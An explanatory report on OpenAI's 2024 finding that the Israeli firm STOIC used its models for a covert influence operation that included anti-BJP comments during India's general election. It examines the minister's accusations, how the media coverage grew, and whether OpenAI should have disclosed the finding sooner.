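# India's political reaction to OpenAI's 2024 report on STOIC and the general election

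## What did OpenAI find about STOIC and the Indian election?

On 30 May 2024, two days before the last day of voting in India's general election, OpenAI, the American company behind ChatGPT, announced that an Israeli political campaign firm named STOIC had used the company's language models in an influence operation. An influence operation is an organised effort to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind it or what they want. Some of the output was English-language comments that criticised India's ruling party, the Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP), and praised the main opposition party, the Indian National Congress. Rajeev Chandrasekhar, a minister in the BJP government, called this a danger to democracy, blamed Indian parties and complained that the news came late, according to ThePrint's *OpenAI, Meta take down several accounts from Israel, China targeting Indian elections*. OpenAI's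 39-page report covers the Indian activity in about half a dozen sentences.

### The election and the report

Prime Minister Narendra Modi's BJP was in power when the election began. Voters were choosing the 543 members of the Lok Sabha, the lower house of parliament. According to the Press Information Bureau's *India General Election 2024*, the Election Commission scheduled voting on seven days, known as phases, with all votes to be counted on 4 June.

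| Phase | Polling day (2024) | Constituencies voting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 April | 102 |
| 2 | 26 April | 89 |
| 3 | 7 May | 94 |
| 4 | 13 May | 96 |
| 5 | 20 May | 49 |
| 6 | 25 May | 57 |
| 7 | 1 June | 57 |

(The last column adds up to 544 because one constituency in Manipur voted on two days.)

OpenAI dated only one comment about India, placing it in the first four days of May, between the second and third phases of voting. At that point 353 constituencies had yet to vote, compared with 57 when OpenAI published its report.

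OpenAI published a short announcement, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), and a full report, *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (2024). Ben Nimmo, the principal investigator on its intelligence and investigations team, wrote the report. Michigan Public's *In a first, OpenAI removes influence operations* noted that it was the company's first of this kind. The report covered five operations OpenAI had disrupted over three months. Two came from Russia, one from China and one from Iran, and STOIC ran the fifth. OpenAI nicknamed STOIC's operation Zero Zeno, after Zeno, the founder of Stoic philosophy, and the near-zero engagement it attracted.

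OpenAI's announcement is dated 30 May 2024, but the separate web page for the Zero Zeno case study, OpenAI's *Operation "Zero Zeno"* (2024), is dated 1 May. OpenAI did not disclose the operation on that earlier date, when five phases of voting were still to come. The page reprints a chapter of the May report and discusses X posts from as late as 4 May, and elsewhere in the report OpenAI gives follower counts that it took on 23 May.

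### How the operation worked

OpenAI banned what it called a cluster of accounts operated from Israel, but did not say how many. The operators used its models to create fictional personas with short biographies, varied by age, gender and location, and then to write web articles and large numbers of short comments.

Fake accounts posted the comments, mainly on X, Facebook and Instagram. Many had profile pictures that appeared to come from a generative adversarial network, an older kind of image-generating AI whose fake faces anyone can download. Several accounts used the same face, and sometimes two of them commented on the same post. The operators published the longer articles on four websites that posed as activist groups concerned with Gaza and with relations between Jews and Muslims.

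The operators also faked engagement with their own posts. One fake account would post a comment and others would reply, with the models writing both the comment and the replies. OpenAI reproduced a post on X where the operation had generated every visible reply. The operation also commented on posts by well-known Western figures, but these comments were usually unrelated to the posts. For example, a complaint about Qatar "buying up" America appeared below a post about Donald Trump's taste in music.

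When the operators tried to research Israelis who had commented publicly on the Histadrut, Israel's trade union organisation, OpenAI's models refused to supply personal information. The operation acquired new fake accounts when social media companies disabled its existing ones.

OpenAI had an unusual but partial view of the operation. Its later review, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), says the company typically sees such actors at an intermediate point, after they have obtained their social media accounts and before they publish the finished posts. OpenAI can therefore see who is writing what better than it can see who reads it, and in the May announcement it conceded that it does not always know how people distribute what its products generate.

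### The Indian part

Most of STOIC's content was not about India. One group of posts attacked UNRWA, the United Nations agency for Palestinian refugees, and another warned Canadians about "radical Islamists". A third accused pro-Palestinian protesters at American universities of promoting antisemitism and terrorism, and a fourth presented Qatari investment as a threat to the American way of life. Posts in Hebrew praised the Histadrut and its leaders. The operators turned to India last, in May, and seem to have been preparing something for Ghana as well. In its overview of the five operations, OpenAI described STOIC's subject as the Gaza conflict and, "to a lesser extent", the Histadrut and the Indian elections.

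STOIC's campaigns covered a trade union federation, a war, a foreign election and Ghana. This range looks more like work for different clients than support for a single cause, which fits OpenAI's description of STOIC as a firm for hire. OpenAI named no client for any of the work. Press reports said an Israeli ministry paid for STOIC's campaign aimed at American lawmakers, which the minister denied according to Michigan Public (2024), but those reports do not concern India.

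The best evidence of how the Indian comments came about is a screenshot of three posts that one X account made between 1 and 4 May. The first looks like an attempt to give the account a personality. The second is about Canada and embeds a post from the operation's main Canadian account, and the third is about India. OpenAI found other accounts that had switched from Canada to the United States, India or the Histadrut, sometimes to more than one of them. At least some of the Indian comments therefore came from accounts that STOIC already had, and their recent posts about Canada probably made them unconvincing as Indian voters.

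In its May report, OpenAI said it had disrupted "some activity focused on the Indian elections" less than 24 hours after that activity began. In October, it summarized the episode by saying that Zero Zeno had "briefly" generated comments about the Indian elections and that it had disrupted this within 24 hours. Unlike the October summary, the May wording allows for other India-focused activity that lasted longer.

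The 24 hours also cover only the time until OpenAI intervened. OpenAI can close an account on its own service, but a comment already on X stays there until X or the account's owner removes it. OpenAI did not publish the number of Indian comments, the number of accounts that posted them or the day it intervened. Everything it did publish points to a small effort, but nobody outside the companies can work out from the report how small it was.

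### How far it spread

To judge the reach of each operation OpenAI used the Breakout Scale, which Nimmo had devised in 2020 for the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. The difficulty it addresses is that outsiders rarely know what an influence operation is trying to achieve and so cannot tell whether it has succeeded. What they can observe is how far the material travels. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, therefore sorted operations by the number of platforms and communities they reach:

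- Category One: one community on one platform.
- Category Two: one community across several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
- Category Three: several communities across several platforms.
- Category Four: mainstream media outside social media pick the material up.
- Category Five: celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- Category Six: it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

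OpenAI put Zero Zeno in Category Two. The operation posted on several platforms and websites, but OpenAI found no evidence that people outside the network had amplified it to any significant degree. The engagement it did get seemed to come from its own fake accounts. Its Canadian YouTube channel, for example, had one video and no views as of 25 April. None of the other four operations was rated higher. Nimmo told Michigan Public that such groups had new technology but still faced "the old problem of how to get people to fall for it".

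OpenAI cautioned that the engagement its investigators could still see might be incomplete, because Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, and X had already disabled many of the accounts. The rating also covers the operation as a whole, and OpenAI published no separate engagement figures for the Indian comments. Still, those comments are unlikely to have done better than the rest, since OpenAI interrupted them within a day and the accounts posting them had hardly any followers.

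*Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* (2026) raises a more basic doubt about the scale, arguing that it suits operations meant to go viral and works less well for those that can succeed without wide exposure. STOIC's comments could be either kind. If the replies under a politician's post were meant for the public, Category Two is a fair verdict of failure. But they might also have been meant for the politician, or for an aide reading them to gauge the public mood, and the scale would not capture any effect on those readers.

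### What Meta and outside researchers saw

Meta published its own findings on STOIC on 29 May (Arab News, *Meta removes over 500 Israeli social media accounts misleading public*, 2024), one day before OpenAI. *Adversarial Threat Report*, by Meta's security staff (Franklin, Hundley and colleagues, 2024), listed 510 Facebook accounts, 32 Instagram accounts, 11 pages and one group that the company had removed. About 500 accounts followed one or more of the pages, fewer than 100 had joined the group, and about 2,000 followed one or more of the Instagram accounts. The operation's real following may have been smaller, since it appeared to have bought likes and followers from Vietnam. Real users sometimes replied to its comments, often to call them propaganda.

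OpenAI and Meta both attribute the operation to STOIC. Franklin and colleagues report that Meta found links to the firm, banned it and sent it a cease and desist letter. Neither company published the evidence behind its attribution, and OpenAI shares threat indicators with its peers, so the two findings are not wholly independent. But each company examined its own records, so their agreement makes the attribution a good deal stronger than either finding would be alone.

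Meta's report does not corroborate OpenAI's findings on India. It named the United States and Canada as the STOIC network's main targets and did not mention India in connection with it. India appears elsewhere in the report, chiefly in the account of an unrelated network from China that posed as Sikh activists and criticised the Indian government. ThePrint covered both companies' findings in one article, under a headline that mentioned Israel, China, the Indian elections and Sikh groups together, so a hurried reader could easily have mistaken Meta's findings about the Chinese network for confirmation of OpenAI's about STOIC.

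Arab News reported that Meta removed the network in the first quarter of 2024. The Indian comments began in May, so Meta's silence about them does not count against OpenAI's finding. When the news broke in India, OpenAI was the only source for the claim that STOIC had worked against the BJP.

Outside researchers had been following the wider network for months by then. Marc Owen Jones, an academic who studies online manipulation, first reported on it in early February. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, followed on 14 February with *Suspicious accounts on X amplify allegations against UNRWA* (2024), which described more than 130 X accounts that were repeating accusations against UNRWA, mostly in replies to American politicians. Its researchers examined 114 of the accounts closely and found that 111 had been created on just two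 days in September 2023. In late March, DFRLab published *Inauthentic campaign amplifying Islamophobic content targeting Canadians* (2024), about a fake Canadian non-profit and the accounts on three platforms that promoted it. The researchers could not tell who was behind either campaign and found no Indian targets in either. Meta opened its investigation after reading the February study.

The closest thing to outside evidence on India came in December 2024, half a year after the election. DFRLab's *Inauthentic X accounts targeted American and Canadian politicians amid student protests* (2024) described more than fifty further X accounts, at least twelve of which had promoted a website that Meta and OpenAI linked to STOIC. Five of them had Indian names and wrote to Indian politicians in English. On 12 May, the day before the fourth phase of voting, two of the five replied within seconds of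 each other to Tejasvi Surya, a BJP member of parliament, criticising his party. Others sent messages of support to Rahul Gandhi, the Congress leader. One of the two that replied to Surya had also complained about Qatar to an American congressman, and OpenAI had described the same switching between subjects.

If STOIC ran these accounts, its commenting on India continued for at least a week after the post in OpenAI's screenshot, so the episode lasted longer than OpenAI's October summary implies. The link is plausible but unproven. DFRLab said only that a connection was possible, partly because X had by then suspended most of the older accounts it might have compared with the new ones. It did not show that OpenAI's models had written the replies. It also cited the fact that all the accounts had stopped posting by 28 May, which it placed just after Meta and OpenAI published their findings.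 But Meta published on 29 May and OpenAI on 30 May, shortly after the accounts stopped, so publication cannot explain why they stopped when they did.

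## What did the minister and the parties claim, and does the evidence support them?

Rajeev Chandrasekhar reacted to OpenAI's report both as one of the company's regulators and as a politician running against the party STOIC had praised. He was minister of state (a junior minister) for electronics and information technology, and the BJP's parliamentary candidate against Congress's Shashi Tharoor in Thiruvananthapuram, in the southern state of Kerala. Ritam Digital (2024) reported that in early March his ministry told OpenAI, Google and other companies with generative AI platforms that their services must not produce responses that "threaten the integrity of the electoral process". Chandrasekhar called that advisory a signal of legislation to come. Voting in his own contest had already taken place on 26 April, before STOIC's comments about India began.

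### The minister's statement

Chandrasekhar posted his reaction on X on 31 May, the day before the last phase of voting. Firstpost's *'Very dangerous threat'* (2024) embedded the post and ThePrint printed its full text. In four sentences he made six claims:

- The BJP "was and is the target of influence operations, misinformation and foreign interference".
- The interference was "being done by and/or on behalf of some Indian political parties".
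- It was a "very dangerous threat to our democracy".
- "Vested interests in India and outside" were driving it.
- Someone needed to investigate and expose it.
- The platforms should have published their findings "much earlier" instead of waiting until the election was nearly over.

Free Press Journal (2024) presented the post as the BJP's reaction. Chandrasekhar did not name Congress in the post, but he did in a television interview that day with Arnab Goswami, editor-in-chief of the Republic network. According to Republic Bharat's *'Threat to Democracy', Says BJP After Open AI's Sensational Claim* (2024), he cited "three clear pieces of evidence": deepfake videos made in India and spread by Congress accounts, Facebook data on overseas accounts campaigning against Modi and the BJP, and OpenAI's report.

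The deepfakes would count against Congress if its accounts did spread them, but they were a domestic matter unrelated to an Israeli firm. When Chandrasekhar cited Facebook data, he was probably referring to the report Meta had published two days earlier. The network in that report relevant to India was a Chinese one posing as Sikhs. ThePrint reported that Meta had removed the network's 37 Facebook accounts, 13 pages and handful of groups and Instagram accounts before it built an audience. Meta did not connect the network with any Indian party. OpenAI's report described a foreign operator and no Indian one. None of this evidence linked Congress to a foreign operation, as Chandrasekhar's accusation required.

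### Was the BJP a target?

The minister was right that STOIC's operation targeted the BJP. OpenAI reported that STOIC's comments criticised the party. In a one-line summary quoted by Republic World (2024), it called STOIC a "for-hire Israeli threat actor" and listed "anti-BJP" content among its output. The accounts that DFRLab found replying to a BJP member of parliament also support his claim, if they were STOIC's.

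Some of the minister's wording went further than the evidence. He said in the present tense that the BJP "is" a target, but OpenAI had intervened early in May and the accounts DFRLab identified had stopped posting by 28 May. He also spoke of misinformation, but OpenAI described only criticism of one party and praise for another, and identified no false statement about the BJP. The deception it documented was about who was posting the comments, which would not have misled anyone had they come from a real voter.

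### Who paid STOIC?

OpenAI identified who ran the operation but not who paid for it. Its report does not support Chandrasekhar's claim that the work was done "by and/or on behalf of some Indian political parties". STOIC ran the accounts, so the work was not done "by" an Indian party in any direct sense. To show that STOIC acted on a party's behalf, Chandrasekhar would have needed a contract, a payment, a message or a witness.

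The minister's evidence was the content of the comments. Comments that praise Congress would suit Congress, so it is reasonable to consider the party a possible client. But a wealthy supporter could have hired STOIC without the party's knowledge, as could a business with a grievance against the government, or another state. There may also have been no client. A campaign firm could post about a large election to have something to show prospective customers, and OpenAI's discovery that STOIC was also preparing something for Ghana would fit that explanation.

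The Indian comments look more like a trial run than work commissioned by a party, though few details are known. They were in English, and an Indian party would surely have asked for Hindi. They also started after two of the seven phases of voting, and at least some came from accounts that had just been posting about Canada. But this is weak evidence, because STOIC seems to have done careless work for a paying client elsewhere. JNS's *J'lem pans 'NYT' story accusing it of covert campaign to influence Congress* reports that in the firm's American campaign, accounts posing as black men posted about being middle-aged Jewish women.

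That American campaign is the only STOIC work for which there is good evidence of a client. On 5 June 2024, the day after India counted its votes, the New York Times reported that Israel's Ministry of Diaspora Affairs was paying STOIC $2 million to influence American lawmakers. *A covert Israeli online influence campaign tried to sway American lawmakers* (Huo, 2024) reports that the aim was to keep Democrats supporting Israel during the war in Gaza. According to JNS, the Times relied on documents and on four unnamed current and former members of the ministry. The Israeli watchdog group FakeReporter published technical evidence the same day. It had found five websites that shared an internet address, and their source code referred to STOIC's web domain and to a user whose name resembled a STOIC co-founder's.

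The ministry told JNS that it does not run disinformation campaigns and that claims of a connection with STOIC were unfounded. The minister, Amichai Chikli, also denied it. Neither seems to have explained the documents, and a flat denial is weak evidence against those documents and several insiders. FakeReporter's code supports the link between STOIC and the websites, though it does not by itself show who paid.

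Ynetnews' *Israel runs covert influence campaign targeting US lawmakers, report*, Huo and JNS all describe the $2 million as payment for the campaign aimed at Americans, and none of the three mentions India. DFRLab's *Sockpuppet network impersonating Americans and Canadians amplifies pro-Israel narratives on X* (2024) attributes the finding about the ministry to the Times, the Israeli newspaper Haaretz and FakeReporter, in a passage about American and Canadian targets. A ministry trying to shore up foreign support for Israel also had little to gain from attacking Modi, whose government was on good terms with Israel. If the Times is right, STOIC had one client with no obvious interest in the Indian election. The client for the Indian comments, if there was one, remains unknown.

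The evidence therefore supports only part of Chandrasekhar's claim about "vested interests in India and outside". STOIC was an outside commercial interest, but the only evidence of an interest inside India is the content of the comments.

### Was it a threat to democracy?

If the phrase means that the comments moved votes, or came close to doing so, the evidence is against it. OpenAI found little or no engagement from outside the network and put the operation in Category Two. STOIC's American campaign ran for months with hundreds of fake accounts. FakeReporter counted just over 40,000 followers, according to Ynetnews, and many of them may have been bots. By comparison, the Indian effort lasted a few weeks at most, in an election where more than 640 million votes were counted, according to *AI's 'positive role' during Indian polls amidst deepfakes disinformation* (Shukla and Schneier, 2024).

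Shukla and Schneier also report that Indian campaigns themselves made deepfakes of candidates, celebrities and dead politicians, and that by some estimates millions of voters saw deepfakes during the election. They concluded, however, that campaigns, candidates and activists mostly used AI constructively, for ordinary political work that included mudslinging. That judgement is open to dispute, but STOIC's comments were among the uses of AI in this election that reached the fewest people.

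Chandrasekhar's warning makes more sense as a point about precedent. A foreign campaign firm used fake accounts to target the Indian election while voting was under way, and no public evidence yet shows who wanted this done. OpenAI reported that the people behind all five operations used its models to write more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have produced alone. A firm with no staff in India could therefore produce passable comments on Indian politics in an afternoon and try again at the next election with better accounts.

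Achiya Schatz, who heads FakeReporter, told Huo that covert campaigns of this sort are manipulative and in many ways anti-democratic, because they push "people's decision-making away from reality". He was talking about the American campaign, but his objection applies equally to fake Indian voters. On this view, the Indian comments were wrong even if nobody read them. That is a good reason to stop such operations and find out who orders them, but it does not show that this one was "very dangerous".

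### How the story grew

Much of the Indian coverage stayed close to OpenAI's text. PTI's *OpenAI Disrupts Israel-Based Firm's Election Interference in India*, a news agency report of 31 May, said in its first sentence that the operation had not gained a significant audience. Some other reports were less exact. Kerala Kaumudi's *'Comments harshly criticising BJP, PM Modi'; OpenAI shares shocking details* said that STOIC wanted people to "overthrow" the BJP government and that OpenAI had blocked many social media accounts. OpenAI had not described that aim, and the accounts it banned were on its own service.

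The largest exaggeration appeared in Organiser, a weekly linked to the Rashtriya Swayamsevak Sangh (RSS), the Hindu nationalist organisation from which the BJP grew. Organiser's *OpenAI report reveals Israeli firm STOIC's AI-driven anti-BJP, pro-Congress propaganda* (2024) came out on 1 June, the last day of voting. It put India first among the countries STOIC had targeted, although OpenAI had put it last, and left out the Category Two rating. It also embedded a post by an X user, Bala, who wrote that pundits had been shocked by a "spike in Congress social media impressions in the last 6 months", given the party's "negligible ground support". Bala then cited OpenAI's report as if it explained the spike.

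STOIC's Indian comments began in May, so they could not have caused the growth Organiser described in the first five of the six months before 31 May. They could not have caused much in the sixth either, because almost nobody outside the network engaged with them. Organiser gave no figures for the spike, so it is hard to say how large it was or whether it happened. If it did, public support for Congress is a simpler explanation than an Israeli firm. The party won 99 seats in the count on 4 June, up from 52 in 2019, so its support on the ground was far from negligible.

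A second post in the same article said that OpenAI had "busted 5 such covert operators", just after a sentence about the attempt to influence the Indian election. OpenAI had disrupted five operations, but it reported activity about the Indian election from only one of them. Organiser was more careful than the minister about the operation's funding, asking who had financed it without giving an answer.

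Rajesh Singh, a contributor to the Vivekananda International Foundation, a think tank in New Delhi, complained in an article of 7 June that the Indian and Western media had, with some exceptions, given the affair little coverage, and that nobody had looked into STOIC's background. He conceded that parts of the Indian press and television had discussed it for a couple of days. PTI, ThePrint, Firstpost, Free Press Journal, the Republic network and the fact-checking site BOOM all covered it. The evidence better supports a complaint about depth, because most of these reports only paraphrased OpenAI and quoted Chandrasekhar. Singh was wrong that no one had investigated STOIC. DFRLab had been tracking the network since February, and the Times and FakeReporter had published their findings on the firm two days before his article.

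Singh also linked India to STOIC's posts aimed at North Americans and its posts in Hebrew, though as OpenAI described them, neither were about India. He thought STOIC had chosen American and Canadian audiences because both countries have many critics of Modi and supporters of Khalistan, the separate Sikh state that some activists want. He took the Hebrew posts as an attempt to turn Israelis against India.

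### Replies, and the same quarrel in reverse

There is no known reply from Congress or any other opposition party to Chandrasekhar's accusation. The reports in ThePrint and Firstpost quote him but nobody from Congress. If Congress did stay silent, that is weak evidence either way, because he made the accusation on the eve of the final vote and produced no document for the party to answer. STOIC did not respond to NPR, the American broadcaster for which Huo was writing. The Israeli ministry's denial concerned the American campaign. Michael Oren, a former Israeli ambassador to Washington, called for an investigation in Israel, but he too was worried about damage to relations with the United States.

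Fifteen months earlier, the two Indian parties had been on opposite sides of a very similar argument. In February 2023, an international group of journalists exposed "Team Jorge", a group of Israeli contractors who claimed to have manipulated more than 30 elections. OCCRP's *Hacks, Bots and Blackmail* recounts that the group's leader quoted 15 million euros for a presidential campaign to reporters posing as middlemen for an African client. His minimum was 6 million for a job with only two months to go. The evidence the reporters saw suggested that the group had meddled in at least two presidential elections. Press reports also linked its software for running fake accounts to campaigns in several countries, including India.

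Congress called a press conference and demanded an investigation, as Editorji's *Congress seeks probe into Israeli firm's 'use' in elections in India* reported. Its spokesman Pawan Khera alleged that the ruling BJP was "hijacking" India's democracy with the help of an Israeli agency. His main argument was that Team Jorge spread disinformation in much the same way as the BJP's IT cell, the party's online campaign unit. His colleague Supriya Shrinate added that if the government did nothing, it would mean the government itself was seeking help to interfere in elections.

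Congress's claims in 2023 were no better as proof than Chandrasekhar's argument in 2024. Khera inferred a business relationship from similar methods, Shrinate inferred guilt from inaction, and Chandrasekhar inferred who the client was from whom the content favoured. None of them produced evidence that an Indian party had hired an Israeli firm. Congress was in opposition in 2023 and could only ask for an investigation, but Chandrasekhar belonged to the government that could have ordered one.

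A similar dispute arose in February 2025 over American money, without any mention of STOIC. GZERO Media's *Trump, Musk sow election interference controversy in India* reports that the BJP accused the Congress leader Rahul Gandhi of seeking foreign interference before the 2024 election. Congress denied it and asked the government to investigate President Trump's claims on the subject. India's finance ministry then published figures showing that the American aid agency USAID had given $750 million to seven projects, none of them related to elections. Nobody has published comparable records of who paid for STOIC's Indian comments.

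### Did anyone investigate?

Kerala Kaumudi reported that Chandrasekhar had "rolled out plans to start an inquiry", but did not say who would conduct it or when. The News Minute's *Israeli company attempted to influence voters by targeting BJP* described him as seeking an investigation, and Firstpost also reported a call for one. His post supports their version, since he wrote that the matter needed investigating but did not announce an inquiry. Kerala Kaumudi most likely reported his demand as a plan. Chandrasekhar lost to Tharoor and left the government in June, so he was soon in no position to pursue an inquiry himself.

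He had also told Goswami that he and his colleagues had met Election Commission officials and warned them about interference. But he said the warning concerned misinformation and deepfake videos from parties in India. Republic Bharat reported no response from the Commission, and it is unclear whether the Commission ever looked at STOIC.

In December 2024, Saket Gokhale, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of parliament, asked whether the government had detected any cases since 2020 of "malicious foreign elements" misusing social media to influence what Indian users see. He also asked for details and what action it had taken. In his written reply, *Interference by Malicious Foreign Elements on Social Media Platforms* (Ministry of Information & Broadcasting, 2024), junior minister L. Murugan cited India's 2021 rules for internet companies and stated that the government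 had taken steps "from time to time" to keep platforms accountable. He mentioned no case or inquiry and did not say whether the government had detected anything.

No parliamentary answer naming STOIC has been found either. Someone may still have investigated, since intelligence agencies do not announce their work and Murugan's ministry did not administer the rules he cited. But the BJP stayed in power after the election, and the government would have had a strong reason to publish any finding that Congress had hired STOIC.

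## Should OpenAI have disclosed the finding sooner?

Chandrasekhar's complaint about timing, unlike the rest of his statement, does not depend on who paid STOIC. According to Business Standard, the BJP held that OpenAI should have told the public in May, when it first detected the threat. The 24 hours in OpenAI's report covered only the time it took to intervene, and the public was not told until several weeks later.

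### How long the public waited

OpenAI never said when it intervened. Its screenshot includes a comment about India made between 1 and 4 May. If OpenAI stopped that burst of activity within a day, it acted by 5 May at the latest and published 25 to 29 days later. In the meantime 296 constituencies voted, on 7, 13, 20 and 25 May, and only voters in the 57 constituencies of the last phase could still take the news into account. But OpenAI may have been describing a later burst, in which case the interval was shorter and fewer than four phases passed.

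OpenAI could have mentioned India earlier on its running page about its election work (OpenAI, 2024). It updated the page on 14 May, the day after the fourth of seven phases of India's election. The update covered a tool for spotting AI-generated images, voting information for the European Parliament election and a bill in the US Senate, but it did not mention India.

The time OpenAI needed to investigate probably explains little of the delay. OpenAI said in its announcement that its investigations had taken "days, rather than weeks or months". The investigators also seem to have been watching STOIC's network before it began targeting India, since they reported the view count of its Canadian YouTube channel as of 25 April.

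A more likely reason is that OpenAI was preparing one report on five operations and held the Indian finding for it. OpenAI was still checking a Russian operation's website on 20 May and an Iranian operation's follower counts on 23 May. Meta also reports in batches. It published a report the day before OpenAI's, which Michigan Public described as quarterly. Meta had removed its part of the STOIC network by the end of March, so it took at least eight weeks to tell the public. Reporting in batches makes operations easier to compare, but the timing does not depend on any country's voting days. OpenAI does not appear to have explained its timing.

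### Whom OpenAI told in private

Participants in the dispute conflated three steps that a company can take at different speeds: shutting down the accounts, privately warning other companies or the authorities, and telling the public. OpenAI stopped at least some of the activity quickly but told the public late. Its private warnings are the least documented part of the episode.

OpenAI wrote that it had "shared detailed threat indicators with industry peers", which are technical clues that help other companies find the same network. It did not say when or with which companies it shared them, or whether they covered the Indian comments. This matters because only X could remove the fake accounts on its platform. DFRLab later found accounts with Indian names that may have been STOIC's, and two of them were still replying to a BJP politician on 12 May.

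No known public record shows whether OpenAI told India's Election Commission or the electronics ministry about the finding before 30 May. In its October 2024 review, OpenAI said it had shared intelligence on its election-related cases with "industry partners and relevant stakeholders", which could include an election authority. It had been more specific in August about an Iranian operation that touched on the American presidential race. *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) says OpenAI shared intelligence on that case with "government, campaign, and industry stakeholders".

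The May announcement mentions only industry peers, which is weak evidence that Indian officials were not told. Chandrasekhar's reaction also suggests this, since he would probably have known of a warning to his own ministry, and his complaint reads as if he had just learned of the operation.

OpenAI did have a contact in India. NDTV reported that OpenAI officials had met members of the Election Commission in February 2024 and described the steps they were taking against misuse of AI in the coming election. The Commission would also have been a safer recipient of a confidential warning than the ministry, whose junior minister was a BJP candidate. A warning to the ministry could have given the BJP information that its rivals lacked.

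### What Indian rules required

No Indian rule clearly obliged OpenAI to disclose its finding. The closest thing to one is a voluntary code for elections that social media companies drew up in March 2019 at the Election Commission's urging. The Election Commission of India's *"Voluntary Code of Ethics" by Social Media Platforms* (2019) lists the platforms' main commitments, which are to run voter education campaigns, keep a priority channel for cases the Commission reports, accept its notices of possible violations, make sure that official committees have approved political advertisements, and help make paid advertising transparent. The Commission reports violations to the platforms, which acted on 909 such reports during the 2019 election. None of these commitments requires a platform to tell the Commission about an influence operation it has found.

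OpenAI had not signed the code. The Election Commission of India's *Social Media & Fakes News* (2024), a set of training slides, lists the signatories as X, Google, Facebook, WhatsApp, ShareChat and Koo. In May 2024, the Commission issued an AI advisory to political parties, telling them not to circulate deepfakes and to report fake accounts that resembled their own.

The slides, dated August 2024, also give officials three hours for a first response to misinformation and 24 hours for a detailed one. If the same targets applied in May, OpenAI would have been warning an institution that was supposed to act fast. But the procedure deals with false stories, such as one about voting machines in a politician's car, and it is unclear what officials would have done about fake accounts posting opinions on the BJP.

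Companies have a much stricter duty to report cyber incidents. They must notify CERT-In, the government's computer emergency team, within six hours of noticing one, according to Hunton's *India to require cybersecurity incident reporting within six hours*, a law firm's summary of CERT-In's *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act* (2022). The examples in Khaitan & Co's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team Direction* include probes of critical networks, compromised systems and unauthorised access to data. STOIC used a commercial service to write political comments, against the provider's rules, but OpenAI did not accuse it of breaking into anything. The directions probably did not apply, though a lawyer might read them broadly enough to cover STOIC's conduct.

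Chandrasekhar could therefore fault OpenAI's judgement, but he could not point to an obvious breach. His ministry could have asked AI companies in its March advisory to report foreign interference promptly, but press accounts of the advisory mention no such request.

### Would earlier publication have helped?

Hardly any voters had seen the comments, so disclosing the finding sooner would have done little to help them recognize and discount the propaganda. Supporters of early publication usually cite that benefit.

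Earlier publication would have helped investigators such as DFRLab, which by December had few of the older accounts left for comparison. If OpenAI had published a notice with account names in the first half of May, researchers and Indian journalists would have started looking while more of the evidence was online. The Election Commission could have asked OpenAI and X for records while voting was under way.

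A company that routinely publishes its findings promptly also avoids the suspicion that it chose the timing deliberately. OpenAI published two days before the last vote, which exposed it to that suspicion from both sides. The BJP complained that the news came late, and Congress could equally have complained that an American company had given its opponent a scandal to use just before polling.

Waiting can be defended because attribution takes time and a false accusation during a campaign is hard to undo. OpenAI could have published without naming STOIC, as DFRLab did in March when it reported on the fake Canadian non-profit. But if OpenAI had reported fake comments during the election without saying who was behind them, every party could have blamed whomever it liked.

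Publicity can also give an operation an audience it didn't reach on its own. Far more Indians surely heard of STOIC through Chandrasekhar's post and the coverage that followed than ever saw its comments. But they learned that someone had faked support for Congress, which can hardly have helped the operation. The greater danger was exaggeration, because people who hear about fake critics of the BJP may start to doubt the real ones.

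The objection to earlier disclosure that best fits this case is that a partial finding becomes campaign material. OpenAI had identified an operator but no client, and within a day the minister was blaming Indian parties. If OpenAI had published on 5 May, the BJP could have used the accusation in the 353 constituencies that had yet to vote, instead of the last 57. But Congress and the press would also have had almost four weeks to ask for proof.

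30 May was a poor date to publish the report. Voting was already over in five-sixths of the constituencies that had yet to vote when the Indian comments began, and there was almost no time to test the minister's accusation before the rest voted. A private warning to the Election Commission in early May and a short public notice soon afterwards, with the low engagement stated at the top, would have reduced both problems. Waiting until after the count on 4 June would have kept the finding out of the campaign, but it would have looked as if OpenAI were concealing an operation against the governing party. The delay still did little measurable harm, and nothing suggests that a different date would have changed the result in any constituency.

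### How Canada decides

Canada has a written procedure for deciding when the government should tell voters about interference during a federal campaign. The cabinet introduced it in 2019 as the Critical Election Incident Public Protocol, and that version was still in force in 2024. A panel of five senior public servants decided whether to make an announcement, according to the Government of Canada's *Report on the assessment of the 2021 Critical Election Incident Public Protocol*. All five had to agree. National Observer reported from a government briefing in 2019 that the panel saw an announcement as a last resort and preferred to let journalists and civil society groups expose fake accounts.

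The Government of Canada (2026) announced a revised version in March 2026. The *Cabinet Directive on the Coordinated Response to Threats to Elections* provides for a sixth member from outside government to join the five officials. The panel still works by consensus, and it can respond only from the dissolution of parliament until the result is clear or a new government takes office. Before making an announcement, the panel considers how far the incident undermines a free and fair election, whether it could damage trust in the outcome, and how confident officials are in their information. If the panel decides to make an announcement, it first gives the leaders of all the parties in the House of Commons the same briefing.

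The threshold is deliberately high. The Government of Canada's *Keeping Canada's Election Free and Fair* explains that the panel avoids drawing attention to events that could cause needless concern but do not prevent a fair election. The panel also considers whether an announcement could influence the vote or help the people behind the interference.

An operation as small as STOIC's Indian effort would almost certainly not have met the threshold for a public announcement under Canada's protocol. *Scenarios for Critical Election Incident Public Protocol Review* (2024), an exercise for officials that the Foreign Interference Commission released, pairs low scope and low impact with "No response". Even low scope with high impact leads to "Likely no response". But the protocol's current directive also lists lesser steps, including informing the affected party or candidate, contacting social media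 platforms and raising the matter with a foreign government. In the Indian case, officials would probably have warned the BJP privately and contacted X.

The Canadian protocol governs the government's actions and does not restrict companies, so OpenAI could have published in Canada at any time. STOIC targeted Canadians in 2024, but the protocol did not apply because no federal election was under way.

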